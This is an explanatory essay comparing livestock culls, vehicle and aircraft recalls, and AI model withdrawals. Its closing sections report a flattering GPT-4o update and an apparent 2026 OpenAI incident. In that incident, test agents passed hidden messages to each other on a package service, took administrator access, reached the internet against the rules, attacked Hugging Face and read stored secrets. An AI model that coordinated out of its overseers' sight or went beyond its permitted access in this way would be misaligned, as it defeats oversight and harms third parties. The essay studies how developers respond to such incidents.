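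Trade rules can matter more than biology in the decision to test or cull. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal describes the international standard for highly pathogenic avian influenza, the severe form of bird flu, in *Universal Ostrich Farms Inc. v. Canadian Food Inspection Agency* (2025). A country that stamps out its poultry outbreaks by culling can regain disease-free status as little as 28 days after it finishes, while one that doesn't must go at least 12 months without detecting the disease. Because the wait depends on the policy, even a perfect test of the surviving birds wouldn't shorten it.

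### Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads very easily among cattle, sheep and pigs. By the time British vets found it in February 2001, sheep sales had already carried it around the country, as Thrusfield explains in *Veterinary epidemiology in disease-control policy-making*. The traditional response was to ban livestock movements and kill the animals on infected farms, along with any that had contact with them. On 27 March the government added the *contiguous cull*, which extended the killing to bordering farms. Officials aimed to kill the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of a report and those on bordering farms within 48 hours, but they rarely managed it.

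The new policy came from mathematical models. The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease* describes one from Imperial College, in which the best way to slow the epidemic was to slaughter sick animals within 24 hours and then clear the surrounding 1.5 kilometres of livestock. *Wrong, but Useful* quotes David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, who told a parliamentary inquiry that the models were based on what had been learned from this outbreak. He cited a figure of 17% of contiguous farms, apparently the share that would become infected.

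In the UK's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, officials killed livestock on 2,026 infected farms, on 250 suspected ones, and on another 8,570 as a precaution, according to Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009) in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*. Fewer than one in five of these farms were confirmed cases. Kahn (2009), in *Modeling disease spread*, puts the number of animals killed at nearly six million. That figure seems to include about 2.3 million killed for welfare reasons, mostly because movement bans had left them without feed or space. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* cites losses of £6.5 billion to farming, the food trade and tourism.

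Most of the farms culled as a precaution were probably sound. Tildesley and colleagues cite later work suggesting that the share with infection may have been as low as a few per cent. King's 17% covered only neighbouring farms, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference matters a great deal. If a farm has probability $q$ of being infected, and missing an infected farm would cost another $L$ farms, culling it saves farms on average when

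$$qL > 1-q.$$

When 17% of culled farms are infected, culling reduces total losses only if each infected farm would otherwise lead to the loss of more than about five others. At 3%, that threshold rises to about 32.

Killing sound animals can help in another way, though. It thins out the farms that the virus could reach next, much as a firebreak removes healthy trees. Tildesley and colleagues included this effect when they re-ran the epidemic on a computer with different policies towards neighbouring farms:

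| Policy towards neighbouring farms | Farms losing livestock | Length in days |
|---|---|---|
| The real epidemic | 10,598 | 220 |
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 | 346 |
| Cull the neighbours at lowest risk | 11,405 | 234 |
| Cull neighbours at random | 10,413 | 208 |
| Cull the neighbours at highest risk | 9,287 | 191 |
| Cull all neighbours | 9,223 | 195 |
| Cull every farm within 0.8 km instead | 11,125 | 137 |

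All figures except those in the first row are averages over many simulations. The real cull fell between the random and lowest-risk versions because officials tended to pick small sheep farms, even though cattle farms were at greater risk. Tildesley and colleagues estimate that this poor targeting led to the loss of an extra 1,000 to 2,000 farms. If officials had met their 24- and 48-hour targets and culled every neighbour, the average loss would have fallen to 7,468 farms.

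The benefit of culling neighbouring farms depended on where an outbreak began. In simulated outbreaks starting in Devon, where livestock farms are close together, culling neighbours cut the average loss from 1,029 farms to 469. In Surrey it raised the loss from 30 to 32, because the disease would have died out without it. Tildesley and colleagues conclude that culling too little is far riskier than culling too much. Their model supports this when risk is measured in farms lost, but their critics dispute the model.

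### The case against the models

Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, describe the contiguous cull as a policy "driven by unvalidated predictive models". Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues argue in *Destructive tension* that traditional measures had already brought the spread under control seven days before the contiguous cull began, which would mean the cull can't have turned the epidemic around.

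The cull could still have shortened the epidemic. When each infected farm infects 0.9 others on average, the outbreak is shrinking, but each currently infected farm still leads to nine more infections before it ends. At 0.6, each leads to only one and a half more. So the cull could have saved farms, as the modellers said, even if the critics are right that it wasn't needed to control the disease.

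The evidence for those savings is weaker than the averages suggest. Without a contiguous cull, 95% of the simulated epidemics led to the loss of between 9,499 and 16,188 farms. The real total of 10,598 is inside that range, so chance could have produced it without the cull. The simulations also used an adapted version of a model from 2001, with values estimated from the same epidemic, so they aren't an independent check on the original advice. According to *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity*, that earlier model matched the regional pattern well but predicted only about 12% of the individual farms that reported the disease. A model needs to predict individual farms to be useful for deciding which neighbours to spare, though not for setting national policy.

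Comparing regions doesn't settle the argument either. The Carlisle area, which culled the fewest at-risk farms for each infected one, had 891 of the 2,026 infected farms. That seems to favour the cull, but Carlisle also had dense livestock and heavy early infection from a nearby sheep market, so it would probably have had a bad outbreak under any policy.

### Lumpy skin disease and the case for vaccination

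Vaccination changes the choice because it protects the animals that officials leave alive. Lumpy skin disease spreads mainly through biting insects. When it reached south-eastern Europe in the 2010s, EU law required authorities to kill the whole herd after one confirmed case. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) modelled an alternative, *partial stamping out*, in which authorities kill only the visibly affected animals.

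In *Urgent advice on lumpy skin disease* (2016), Nielsen and EFSA's animal health panel found that vaccination reduced the spread more than any culling policy did, even when the vaccine worked poorly. If 95% of farms vaccinated and 75% of the vaccinated animals were protected, killing only the affected animals (partial culling) was about as likely to eliminate the disease as killing whole herds. EFSA's public summary, *Lumpy skin disease*, calls the two equally effective when vaccination is thorough. Veterinary Practice more cautiously reports that partial culling is suitable if authorities can accept slightly more affected farms or a slightly lower chance of elimination. The panel also wanted field trials of partial culling, since its comparison came from a model.

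Outbreaks in the Balkans fell from 7,483 in 2016 to 385 in 2017, and Farm Contractor Magazine reports that south-eastern Europe had only one in 2018, in European Turkey. The decline is strong evidence that mass vaccination worked, but it doesn't show how much either kind of culling contributed.

### France's whole-herd policy

France detected its first case of lumpy skin disease in Savoie on 29 June 2025. The government restricted cattle movements, vaccinated in the affected areas and killed every herd with a confirmed case. By 12 December it had found 108 outbreaks and killed about 3,000 cattle. That day officials began killing a herd of about 200 in Ariège, in the south-west, after about 50 farmers had tried to stop them, as CNEWS reports in *Dermatose : «la solution, c'est le vaccin»* (2025).

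Annie Genevard, the agriculture minister, defended the policy by warning that the disease could kill 10% of French cattle, more than one and a half million animals. That figure is a worst case. Public Sénat gives 10% as the upper end of the death rate among *infected* cattle, so nearly all cattle in France would have to catch the disease for that many to die. An uncontrolled epidemic could still have been disastrous for farmers.

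Many farmers accepted vaccination but objected to killing the rest of a herd after one case, and their argument became stronger as vaccination spread. On 2 January 2026 officials were due to kill 113 cows vaccinated about two weeks before. Boursorama's *Un nouveau cas de dermatose détecté dans un élevage bovin d'Ariège* (2026) quotes Philippe Lacube, head of the local chamber of agriculture, asking for selective slaughter that would give immune cows a chance. Ariège had by then met the EU's vaccination threshold, which uses the same 95% and 75% as EFSA's calculation but applies them to vaccinated animals rather than protected ones. A dose takes 21 days to work, so these cows weren't reliably immune yet. Lacube's proposal would be easier to defend for a herd vaccinated two months earlier.

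The next day a calf tested positive in a group of about twenty cattle in the mountains. The group lived apart from the main herd, so officials could show that the calf hadn't mixed with it, and they planned to kill only those twenty. The farmers' union Confédération paysanne saw the case as proof that total slaughter wasn't working, according to Pourquoi Docteur's *Dermatose nodulaire : un troisième cas détecté en Ariège* (2026).

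*La D.N.C., un an après* (Personeni, 2026) reports that France has detected no outbreak since January 2026, although some farmers are still struggling psychologically. The absence of outbreaks in summer is stronger evidence of control than their absence in winter, when few insects are about. France combined culling, movement bans and vaccination, so the success can't be credited to whole-herd slaughter alone. *Une campagne vaccinale cruciale pour l'avenir* (Ducasse, 2026) reports that farmers in the Pyrénées-Atlantiques have until 31 December to give their cattle another vaccine dose, which is compulsory in part of the area.

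Switzerland vaccinated several thousand cattle near the border without ever confirming a case, although the virus came within 50 kilometres. It ended compulsory vaccination at the end of September 2026. La Télé's *Dermatose bovine : fin de la vaccination, vigilance maintenue en Suisse* (2026) reports that the country can't regain disease-free status before June 2027.

### The ostriches at Edgewood

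In December 2024 ostriches began dying at Universal Ostrich Farms, which kept about 450 of them in open pens around a pond in Edgewood, British Columbia. Hundreds of wild ducks sometimes visited the pond. The owners didn't report the deaths, and the Canadian Food Inspection Agency learned of them on 28 December from an anonymous tip. Three days later, samples from two dead birds tested positive for bird flu. Forty-one minutes after the result, an inspector ordered the owners to dispose of the whole flock.

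The owners asked for an exemption, which the agency refused on 10 January. The last of the 69 deaths was on 15 January. Later that month the owners asked the agency to test the surviving birds, and it refused again. In June they called for independent tests, claiming that the birds had been healthy for more than four months and had developed herd immunity (CFJC Today, *B.C. ostrich farm calls for independent testing to prevent 'unnecessary destruction'*, 2025).

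The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2025) explained that its policy is not to use tests to spare individual birds once it has confirmed avian flu in a flock. Ostriches can carry the virus without looking ill. In an affidavit quoted by the Richmond Sentinel, agency vet Furness called this "silent shedding" and acknowledged that the agency didn't know how likely the birds were to be infected. She argued that a test would measure only the current risk. It couldn't rule out reinfection or a contaminated farm, where the virus might survive for months, as CFJC Today's *New analysis indicates higher lethality of avian flu at B.C. ostrich farm* reports. Furness also said that the owners had been unable or unwilling to follow the quarantine rules.

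Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Ten months without reported deaths from the disease is good evidence that the original outbreak had ended, but weak evidence against silent infection in a species that often survives the virus. Repeated tests could have reduced that uncertainty, but they couldn't have cleared the soil and the pond, which the agency had good reason to worry about. Reinfection by wild ducks, however, would be a risk for any ostriches kept at that pond, including a flock that had never been ill.

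Trade made the test results even less important. The agency valued Canada's poultry exports at $1.75 billion. If sparing the flock had delayed disease-free status by eleven months, and this had blocked a tenth of those exports, the loss would have been about $160 million, or roughly $400,000 for each of 400 ostriches. The loss could have been far smaller, since some countries accept poultry from unaffected parts of Canada, but they do so because they expect Canada to stamp out the disease elsewhere.

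The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the cull in August 2025. It held that the law allows the agency to destroy animals on mere suspicion, and that the policy was reasonable and didn't have to provide for more testing or a more selective cull. The judges didn't decide whether the surviving birds were infected or whether killing them was the best choice. They refused to consider new evidence of the flock's health because their task was to review the decisions as the agency had made them. They told the owners to take that evidence to the agency or the minister. They also didn't rule separately on the agency's refusal to test the birds after their apparent recovery, because the owners hadn't raised it in the lower court.

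The Supreme Court of Canada (2025) halted the cull in September while it considered whether to hear the case. It declined on 6 November without ruling on the merits, and the agency killed the birds that night, 314 of them according to the Western Standard's *BC ostrich farm sues feds and RCMP for millions*. *PAYBACK* (2026), from the conservative American outlet The Blaze, reports that a tribunal cancelled a $10,000 fine against the farm in February 2026 because the agency had emailed its quarantine notice instead of delivering it in person. The owners sued the government on 30 October 2026 over the occupation of the farm and their losses, and no court has yet tested their allegations.

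### From whole herds to birth cohorts

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, led authorities in the opposite direction. It destroys the brain, and *The model crisis* reports that almost 200,000 cattle had died by the end of the 1990s. Cattle caught it from feed containing contaminated meat and bone meal, not from contact with other cattle. Authorities had no practical test for live cattle, and symptoms usually took years to appear, so they couldn't clear suspect animals by testing or by a short quarantine.

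Several countries at first killed the whole herd after one case of BSE. This removed many cows that had never eaten contaminated feed, and missed others that had eaten it and then moved to another farm. Around 2000, Switzerland and France switched to killing the animals most likely to have been exposed to the same source of infection. Under EU rules, this *cohort* included cattle born in the same herd within a year of the affected animal, and those that may have eaten the same feed as it did in their first year. Officials used birth and movement records to trace these cattle, including any that had since been sold.

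### Where selective removal worked

Culling by cohort worked for BSE because a spared cow couldn't catch the disease from an infected one that officials had missed, and because feed bans were cutting off the source. Without the bans, new calves would have kept eating contaminated feed, and culling older cattle wouldn't have protected them. The method also needed good records, because if a farmer couldn't say which calves had eaten which feed, officials had little choice but to widen the cull.

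When a disease is contagious, the surviving animals have to be kept from infecting each other. The main herd in Ariège was kept physically separate. Canada's bird flu policy allows similar exemptions if the animals belong to a distinct *epidemiological unit*, a group with the same likelihood of exposure, and meet other criteria. The ostriches didn't qualify because people and equipment moved between their open pens. In 2001, British inspectors also gained the power to spare part of a farm if they judged that the disease hadn't reached it.

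Immunity can replace separation, but only once the vaccine has had time to work and only if enough animals respond. In the EFSA model, immunity made it safe to leave the rest of an affected herd alive. Low density also helps. In the Surrey simulations, where density was low, it was enough to kill the animals on infected farms and their known contacts. Even when these biological conditions hold, an authority may still kill the whole group if its trading partners won't accept the survivors.

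## How the scope of a vehicle or aircraft recall is set

Faults don't spread from one car or aircraft to another, so a manufacturer can leave a unit in use if records show that it never received the suspect part or software. Veterinary authorities used birth and feed records the same way for BSE. A manufacturer usually has better records than a farmer, but it has to work out what went wrong before it knows which ones to check.

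### Drawing the boundary

The maker works out when the cause of the fault began, when it ended and which units it affected. If a welding robot was out of adjustment from Tuesday to Thursday, the maker can identify the affected cars by production date. If a supplier delivered bad steel, dates are unreliable, because parts made on one day may sit in a warehouse and go into cars over several weeks. The maker then needs the *lot* number, which identifies parts that the supplier made together from the same material. For software, the maker uses the version number. In each case, the maker ends up with a list of serial numbers, so that owners can check whether their unit is on it.

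The scope of a recall will be wrong if the diagnosis is wrong. In 2008 Honda recalled about 4,000 cars because their airbag inflators, made by the supplier Takata, could burst and throw metal fragments at the driver. The companies blamed production errors that would have affected a limited number of inflators. But inflators outside the recall burst too, and investigators later found that the propellant broke down after years of heat and humidity. The fault was in the design, and American recalls eventually grew to about 67 million inflators.

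Poor records enlarge a recall even when the diagnosis is right. Suppose a brake supplier learns that a batch of 500 parts contained one cracked part. If the car maker recorded which vehicles received that batch, it recalls 500 vehicles. If it knows only that the parts went into some of the 20,000 vehicles it built that season, it has to recall all 20,000. At $100 per inspection, the first recall costs $50,000 and the second costs $2 million.

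The missing record therefore costs $1.95 million, or $97.50 for each of the 20,000 vehicles. If a season's production has a 1% chance of needing such a recall, recording lots is worth up to about 98 cents a vehicle. Even a rough record can shrink the recall. If the factory builds 400 vehicles a day and the maker knows it used up the lot within five days, the maker needs to recall only 2,000 vehicles.

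A maker is also more likely to find the faulty part if the recall is smaller. American owners often leave around a third of recalled vehicles unrepaired, and a maker can phone 500 owners who ignore its letters much more easily than 20,000.

### The American recall report

US federal law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with a safety defect, meaning one that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if it is subject to a significant number of failures in normal use. The number needn't be large, especially if the part is important to safety, and the government doesn't have to prove what causes the failures.

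The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall, but makers start most recalls. A maker that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must send the agency a report within five working days, under NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015). In the report, the maker must state the number of vehicles being recalled, how they differ from similar vehicles left out, and the estimated percentage with the defect. The maker must also keep a list of owners and file at least six quarterly progress reports, according to NHTSA's *Reports, Forms, and Recordkeeping Requirements*.

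The estimated percentage of recalled vehicles that have the defect can be very low. In April 2025 General Motors recalled about 600,000 American pickups and SUVs because some of their engines had badly made parts and could fail on the road. It estimated that 3% had the defect. In 2021 Tesla recalled about 356,000 Model 3 cars over a cable that could wear out and disable the rear camera, and estimated that 1% had the defect.

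GM recalled every vehicle because it couldn't tell from its records which engines were bad. Dealers had to inspect every engine, repair or replace those that failed inspection, and put thicker oil in those that passed. Deming's all-or-none rule supports inspecting them all. With 3% of engines defective, a $300 inspection pays for itself if a failure costs more than $10,000, and an engine that stops on a motorway can easily cause more than $10,000 in damage.

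For a software fault, the estimated share of recalled vehicles with the fault is usually 100%, because every vehicle runs the same code. The robotaxi company Waymo gives that figure in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 driverless vehicles that could pass a stopped school bus. It knew of only 12 traffic citations related to the fault. Unlike GM's recall, in which most of the trucks were sound, Waymo's covered vehicles that all had the fault, though it rarely showed.

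### The door plug on the 737 MAX 9

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a *door plug*, which fills an opening for an emergency exit that some airlines don't need. All 177 people on board survived. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded about 171 MAX 9s with the same type of plug.

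At that point the only evidence against the other aircraft was that they shared a design and a maker. Within days Alaska and United found loose bolts on some of theirs, which made the grounding much easier to justify. The FAA used inspections of 40 aircraft to develop a full inspection procedure, approved it on 24 January and let each aircraft return to service once it had passed. Alaska's first MAX 9 flew again on 26 January, three weeks after the accident.

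The FAA only recommended a visual check for the older 737-900ER, even though it has the same plug, because that model had flown more than 11 million hours without a similar problem.

Investigators concluded that the four bolts that should have held the Alaska plug in place were already missing when the aircraft left the factory. Boeing's workers had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, then closed it without refitting the bolts. Boeing had no record of the work. With complete records, it could have made a short list of aircraft whose plugs had been opened, much as a lot number identifies suspect parts. But a recall limited to that list might have missed the loose bolts on other aircraft. No airline reported a second plug with all four bolts missing, so that fault was probably isolated, while loose bolts were more common.

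Inspection worked well here because a missing bolt stays missing and is easy to see once the panels are off, but the A320 had a different kind of fault.

### One upset and 6,000 A320s

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 operating flight 1230 (AeroMorning, 2025) pitched down without a command from the crew. The upset injured 22 people, according to FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*. Airbus traced it to the elevator aileron computer, which sends commands to the surfaces that control the aircraft's pitch. Airbus found that intense solar radiation might corrupt the computer's data, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025).

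Every computer running the same software version was vulnerable to radiation, even though radiation might disturb only one of them on one flight. An inspection like the one for the MAX 9 would have been useless, because a vulnerable computer would have passed unless radiation happened to strike it during the check.

On 28 November the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to change the computers. The order covered all serial numbers of the listed models, but whether an aircraft needed the change depended on the version installed. EASA (2025) defined version L104 as affected and L103+ as serviceable. About 6,000 aircraft needed the change. Hepher (2025), in *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*, reported that Airbus wanted the work done before the next flight, except for flights to a repair base. Thales, which made the computer, told him that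 it wasn't responsible for the software involved, so its hardware lot numbers would have been little use in setting the recall's scope.

Most of the fleet could return to service quickly because the software fix essentially reversed a recent update. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) says the fix took a few hours at most and airlines could do it between flights, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus said fewer than 100 aircraft still needed to be fixed. The order had come 29 days after the upset, and airlines changed nearly the whole fleet within about three days of the order.

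EASA acted on one event and a preliminary analysis. The copy of its order in *EASA Emergency Airworthiness Directive A320* (2025) calls the malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", but warns that in the worst case the aircraft could exceed its structural limits. When the possible harm is structural failure and the remedy takes a few hours, there is little reason to wait for proof. Regulators have since kept the requirement to replace or modify the affected computers. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) also imposes it, and in July 2026 EASA's *Flight Controls* (2026) replaced the emergency order with a new one on the same computer.

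### Cruise recalls its whole fleet

Driverless cars resemble the A320 case because a crash involving one car can expose a software weakness in all of them. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which moving out of traffic would have been reasonable.

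No other Cruise car had done this, but they all ran the same software and would probably have reacted the same way. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later, and in early November, five weeks after the crash, it recalled the software on all 950 of its vehicles.

Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million to 300 million miles of driving without such a crash to show that an update had brought the rate below that level. Recreating the scene in simulation is far more practical, and investigators replay a failed AI instance's context for the same reason.

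Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, and in 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report. A regulator can't judge whether a fault is shared if the maker doesn't describe the failure properly. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has issued a series of similar recalls while its fleet has grown:

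| Recall | Vehicles | What prompted it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | Collisions with barriers | New software by December 2024 |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Vehicles passing stopped buses | New software by 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | One vehicle driving on into a flooded section | Limits on where and when vehicles drive, with a final fix to follow |
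| Freeway construction, July 2026 | 3,871 | At least 13 entries into work zones | New software by 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents in six weeks | No freeway driving, with a final fix to follow |
| Hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | A collision | New software by 6 November 2026 |

Waymo owns all these vehicles and knows which software each one has, so it can identify exactly which ones a recall should cover. It often finishes the repair before it files the recall. In the recall concerning gates and chains, the last repair came more than four months before the company's report (NHTSA, 2025). A recall like this is mainly a public record of a fault that the company believes it has already fixed.

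Waymo's flood recall followed a single event. On 20 April 2026, an empty vehicle detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. Waymo restricted driving the same day at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The vehicles otherwise kept operating while engineers developed a permanent fix.

This kind of partial restriction makes sense if the vehicles are otherwise safe. Waymo claims its vehicles have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If that is roughly right, taking the whole fleet off the road for a rare fault could put passengers in more danger.

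### Did the remedies work?

Installing an update on every vehicle may not cure the fault. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a feature that keeps its vehicles from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature was already in the software when an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Some vehicles that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo set the recall's boundary at that release and corrected the software's priorities in November.

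In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. Some of the early incidents may have involved vehicles still running the old software. In a letter, Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five violations after Waymo assured it on 5 November 2025 that the updates were in place, but Waymo didn't finish installing them until 17 November.

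At least one later incident had another cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the vehicle drove past (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Federal accident investigators at the NTSB haven't yet determined the probable cause. The update may have fixed the fault Waymo reported without removing other causes of its vehicles passing school buses.

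The evidence against the freeway remedy is stronger. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six entries into construction zones in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May. The company restricted freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, its vehicles had eleven more closed-lane incidents, according to Rivers.

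The list has thirteen events in the 38 days before the update and eleven in the 40 days after it. The comparison is crude because the fleet had grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the first period, and nobody has published the freeway mileage for either period. Still, the remedy clearly didn't solve the problem. California barred the vehicles from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports.

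### Updates that reach every copy

The cost of a recall is the cost of developing the remedy plus the cost of applying it to each unit. If GM's inspections cost $300 each, inspecting 600,000 vehicles would cost $180 million, and recalling half as many would save $90 million. Sending a software fix to another vehicle costs almost nothing, so an operator gains little by working out which vehicles are affected. If the vehicles update automatically, no owner has to bring one in.

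The same update system can give every unit a new fault. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to Windows computers running its Falcon program. The file made Falcon look for a twenty-first input value when only twenty existed, and the error crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. The outage grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks.

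Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't received it, but many that had already crashed couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand, often one at a time.

The mismatch had been in Falcon for months but did no harm until a file used the twenty-first value. Similarly, Waymo's priority feature caused no known trouble at school buses until the August release. Testing Falcon and the new file separately could miss the fault because it appeared only when the two ran together.

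CrowdStrike had released new versions of the program in stages but sent data files like this one to all its customers at once. It now releases those files in stages too. If it had sent this file to 1% of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped the release before the file reached the rest.

Staged release is much less effective against rare faults. If 100 cars run an update for a week and each makes 20 trips a day, they complete 14,000 trips. By the rule of three, a week without failures rules out only failure rates above about one in 4,700 trips. Waymo's August 2025 release didn't reach most of the fleet until mid-September, and the first school-bus incident the company knows of happened on 22 September.

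## Withdrawing an AI model after some of its copies misbehave

An AI developer that runs its own model can change every copy within hours, much as Waymo can update its vehicles. Deciding how much to withdraw is usually harder. The options range from ending a single conversation to shutting down a whole family of models, and the right choice depends on diagnosing the fault correctly.

### Six levels

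The table lists the measures from narrowest to broadest. A *workload* is a group of instances doing the same kind of job, such as one safety test. A *configuration* is the set of instructions, tools, permissions and filters used with the weights.

| Level | What the developer does | Fault it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | Ends an instance and discards its context | A planted instruction or an early mistake in that conversation | Notes and files the instance left elsewhere |
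| One workload | Stops every instance doing that job | A broken task, or a bad tool that those instances share | The same behaviour in other jobs |
| A configuration | Changes instructions, tools, permissions or filters | A wrong rule or a missing safeguard | Any tendency in the weights |
| A model version | Returns to an earlier checkpoint | A fault from recent training | Older faults |
| The whole model | Stops every checkpoint | A fault of unknown age in the weights | Models trained from it or on its output |
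| Derived models | Stops those as well | An inherited fault | Faults in training methods that other models share |

A developer can roll back a model only if it has an earlier checkpoint that it has good reason to think is free of the fault. If it has no such checkpoint and suspects that the fault is in the weights, it has to stop every copy of the model.

Derived models can inherit a fault in two ways. A fine-tuned version starts from the original's weights, and a model trained on the original's output learns to imitate it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues used a model that favoured owls to generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to favour owls too, but only if both had started from the same or closely matched weights. A developer therefore can't rule out an inherited fault just by reading a derived model's training data.

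*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, is an early plan for such withdrawals. It lists five kinds of correction: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities, forbidding some uses, and shutting the model down. O'Brien and colleagues drew on how security teams respond to computer attacks, and advised developers to keep control over access to their models because they cannot correct a model once anyone can download it. The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) turned part of this into a commitment. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risks become unacceptable.

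Both documents mainly cover models that customers use, but the largest withdrawal of 2026 involved a model that OpenAI had never released. OpenAI wrote its own, more detailed plan after that withdrawal.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Every copy had the new weights, so nobody had to search for a faulty one. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

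OpenAI traced the fault to training. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed this had weakened another signal that limited flattery. Results from tests before release and from a trial with a small group of users had looked good, though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off.

This was about as easy as such decisions get, because the fault had appeared with a known update and hundreds of millions of people had been using the previous version. As with the A320's software, reversing the update removed only what it had added, so any flattery already in the previous version remained.

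### OpenAI's decisions in July 2026

OpenAI's next large withdrawal was harder because responders first misidentified what was at fault. The trouble arose in ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret value. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work alone. Most of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, or IM1. A few ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

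The agents could install software from an internal package service. In May, during training, some began leaving messages for each other there. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access late that month. The technical report from OpenAI gives the decisions that followed:

| Date | Decision | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the test continue | Nothing |
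| 5 July | Take the package service offline and revoke the agents' credentials | One shared tool |
| 7 July | Resume cybersecurity tests | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | Stop the test, then block new launches | One workload |
| By 23 July | Shut down all workloads using IM1's family and lock the weights | A family of models |
| 25 July | Stop all training and running of IM1 and models derived from it | Derived models |
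| 29 July | Shut down one more checkpoint | A copy that staff had missed |

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the run. A pause would have delayed the run, but OpenAI could have resumed it later. If a pause costs $1 million and an escape would cost $100 million, pausing is worthwhile when it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the escape.

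A week later, heavy use by the agents crashed the package service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the service offline, saved its storage, blocked the weakness they had found and built a replacement. This was a good response to a flaw in one piece of software. But the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board, which other responders had seen eight days earlier, or understand what the communication meant. So on 7 July OpenAI let the tests resume.

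By early on 8 July agents had internet access again, and by that evening they had a new message board. After the repair, the new service had started empty and the old credentials no longer worked, so the behaviour should have stopped if the old data and credentials were its only cause. Its return suggested that the cause was something the new instances still shared with the old ones, such as their weights or their tasks.

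Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July another alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, and created an administrator account on the package service. By 20 July OpenAI had blocked all new launches of ExploitGym and cut off the research environment's outbound network access. The same day, it found credentials that linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

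OpenAI now treated the weights as suspect as well as the test, so it withdrew the whole model family within three days instead of stopping only that test. The separate order of 25 July presumably covered training runs and derived models that the first shutdown hadn't reached.

On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day staff shut down another checkpoint from the same family, one with little traffic. A developer may save many checkpoints during training, and the ones that hardly anybody uses are easy to overlook. It needs a list of them before an incident, like the lists of serial numbers that car makers have.

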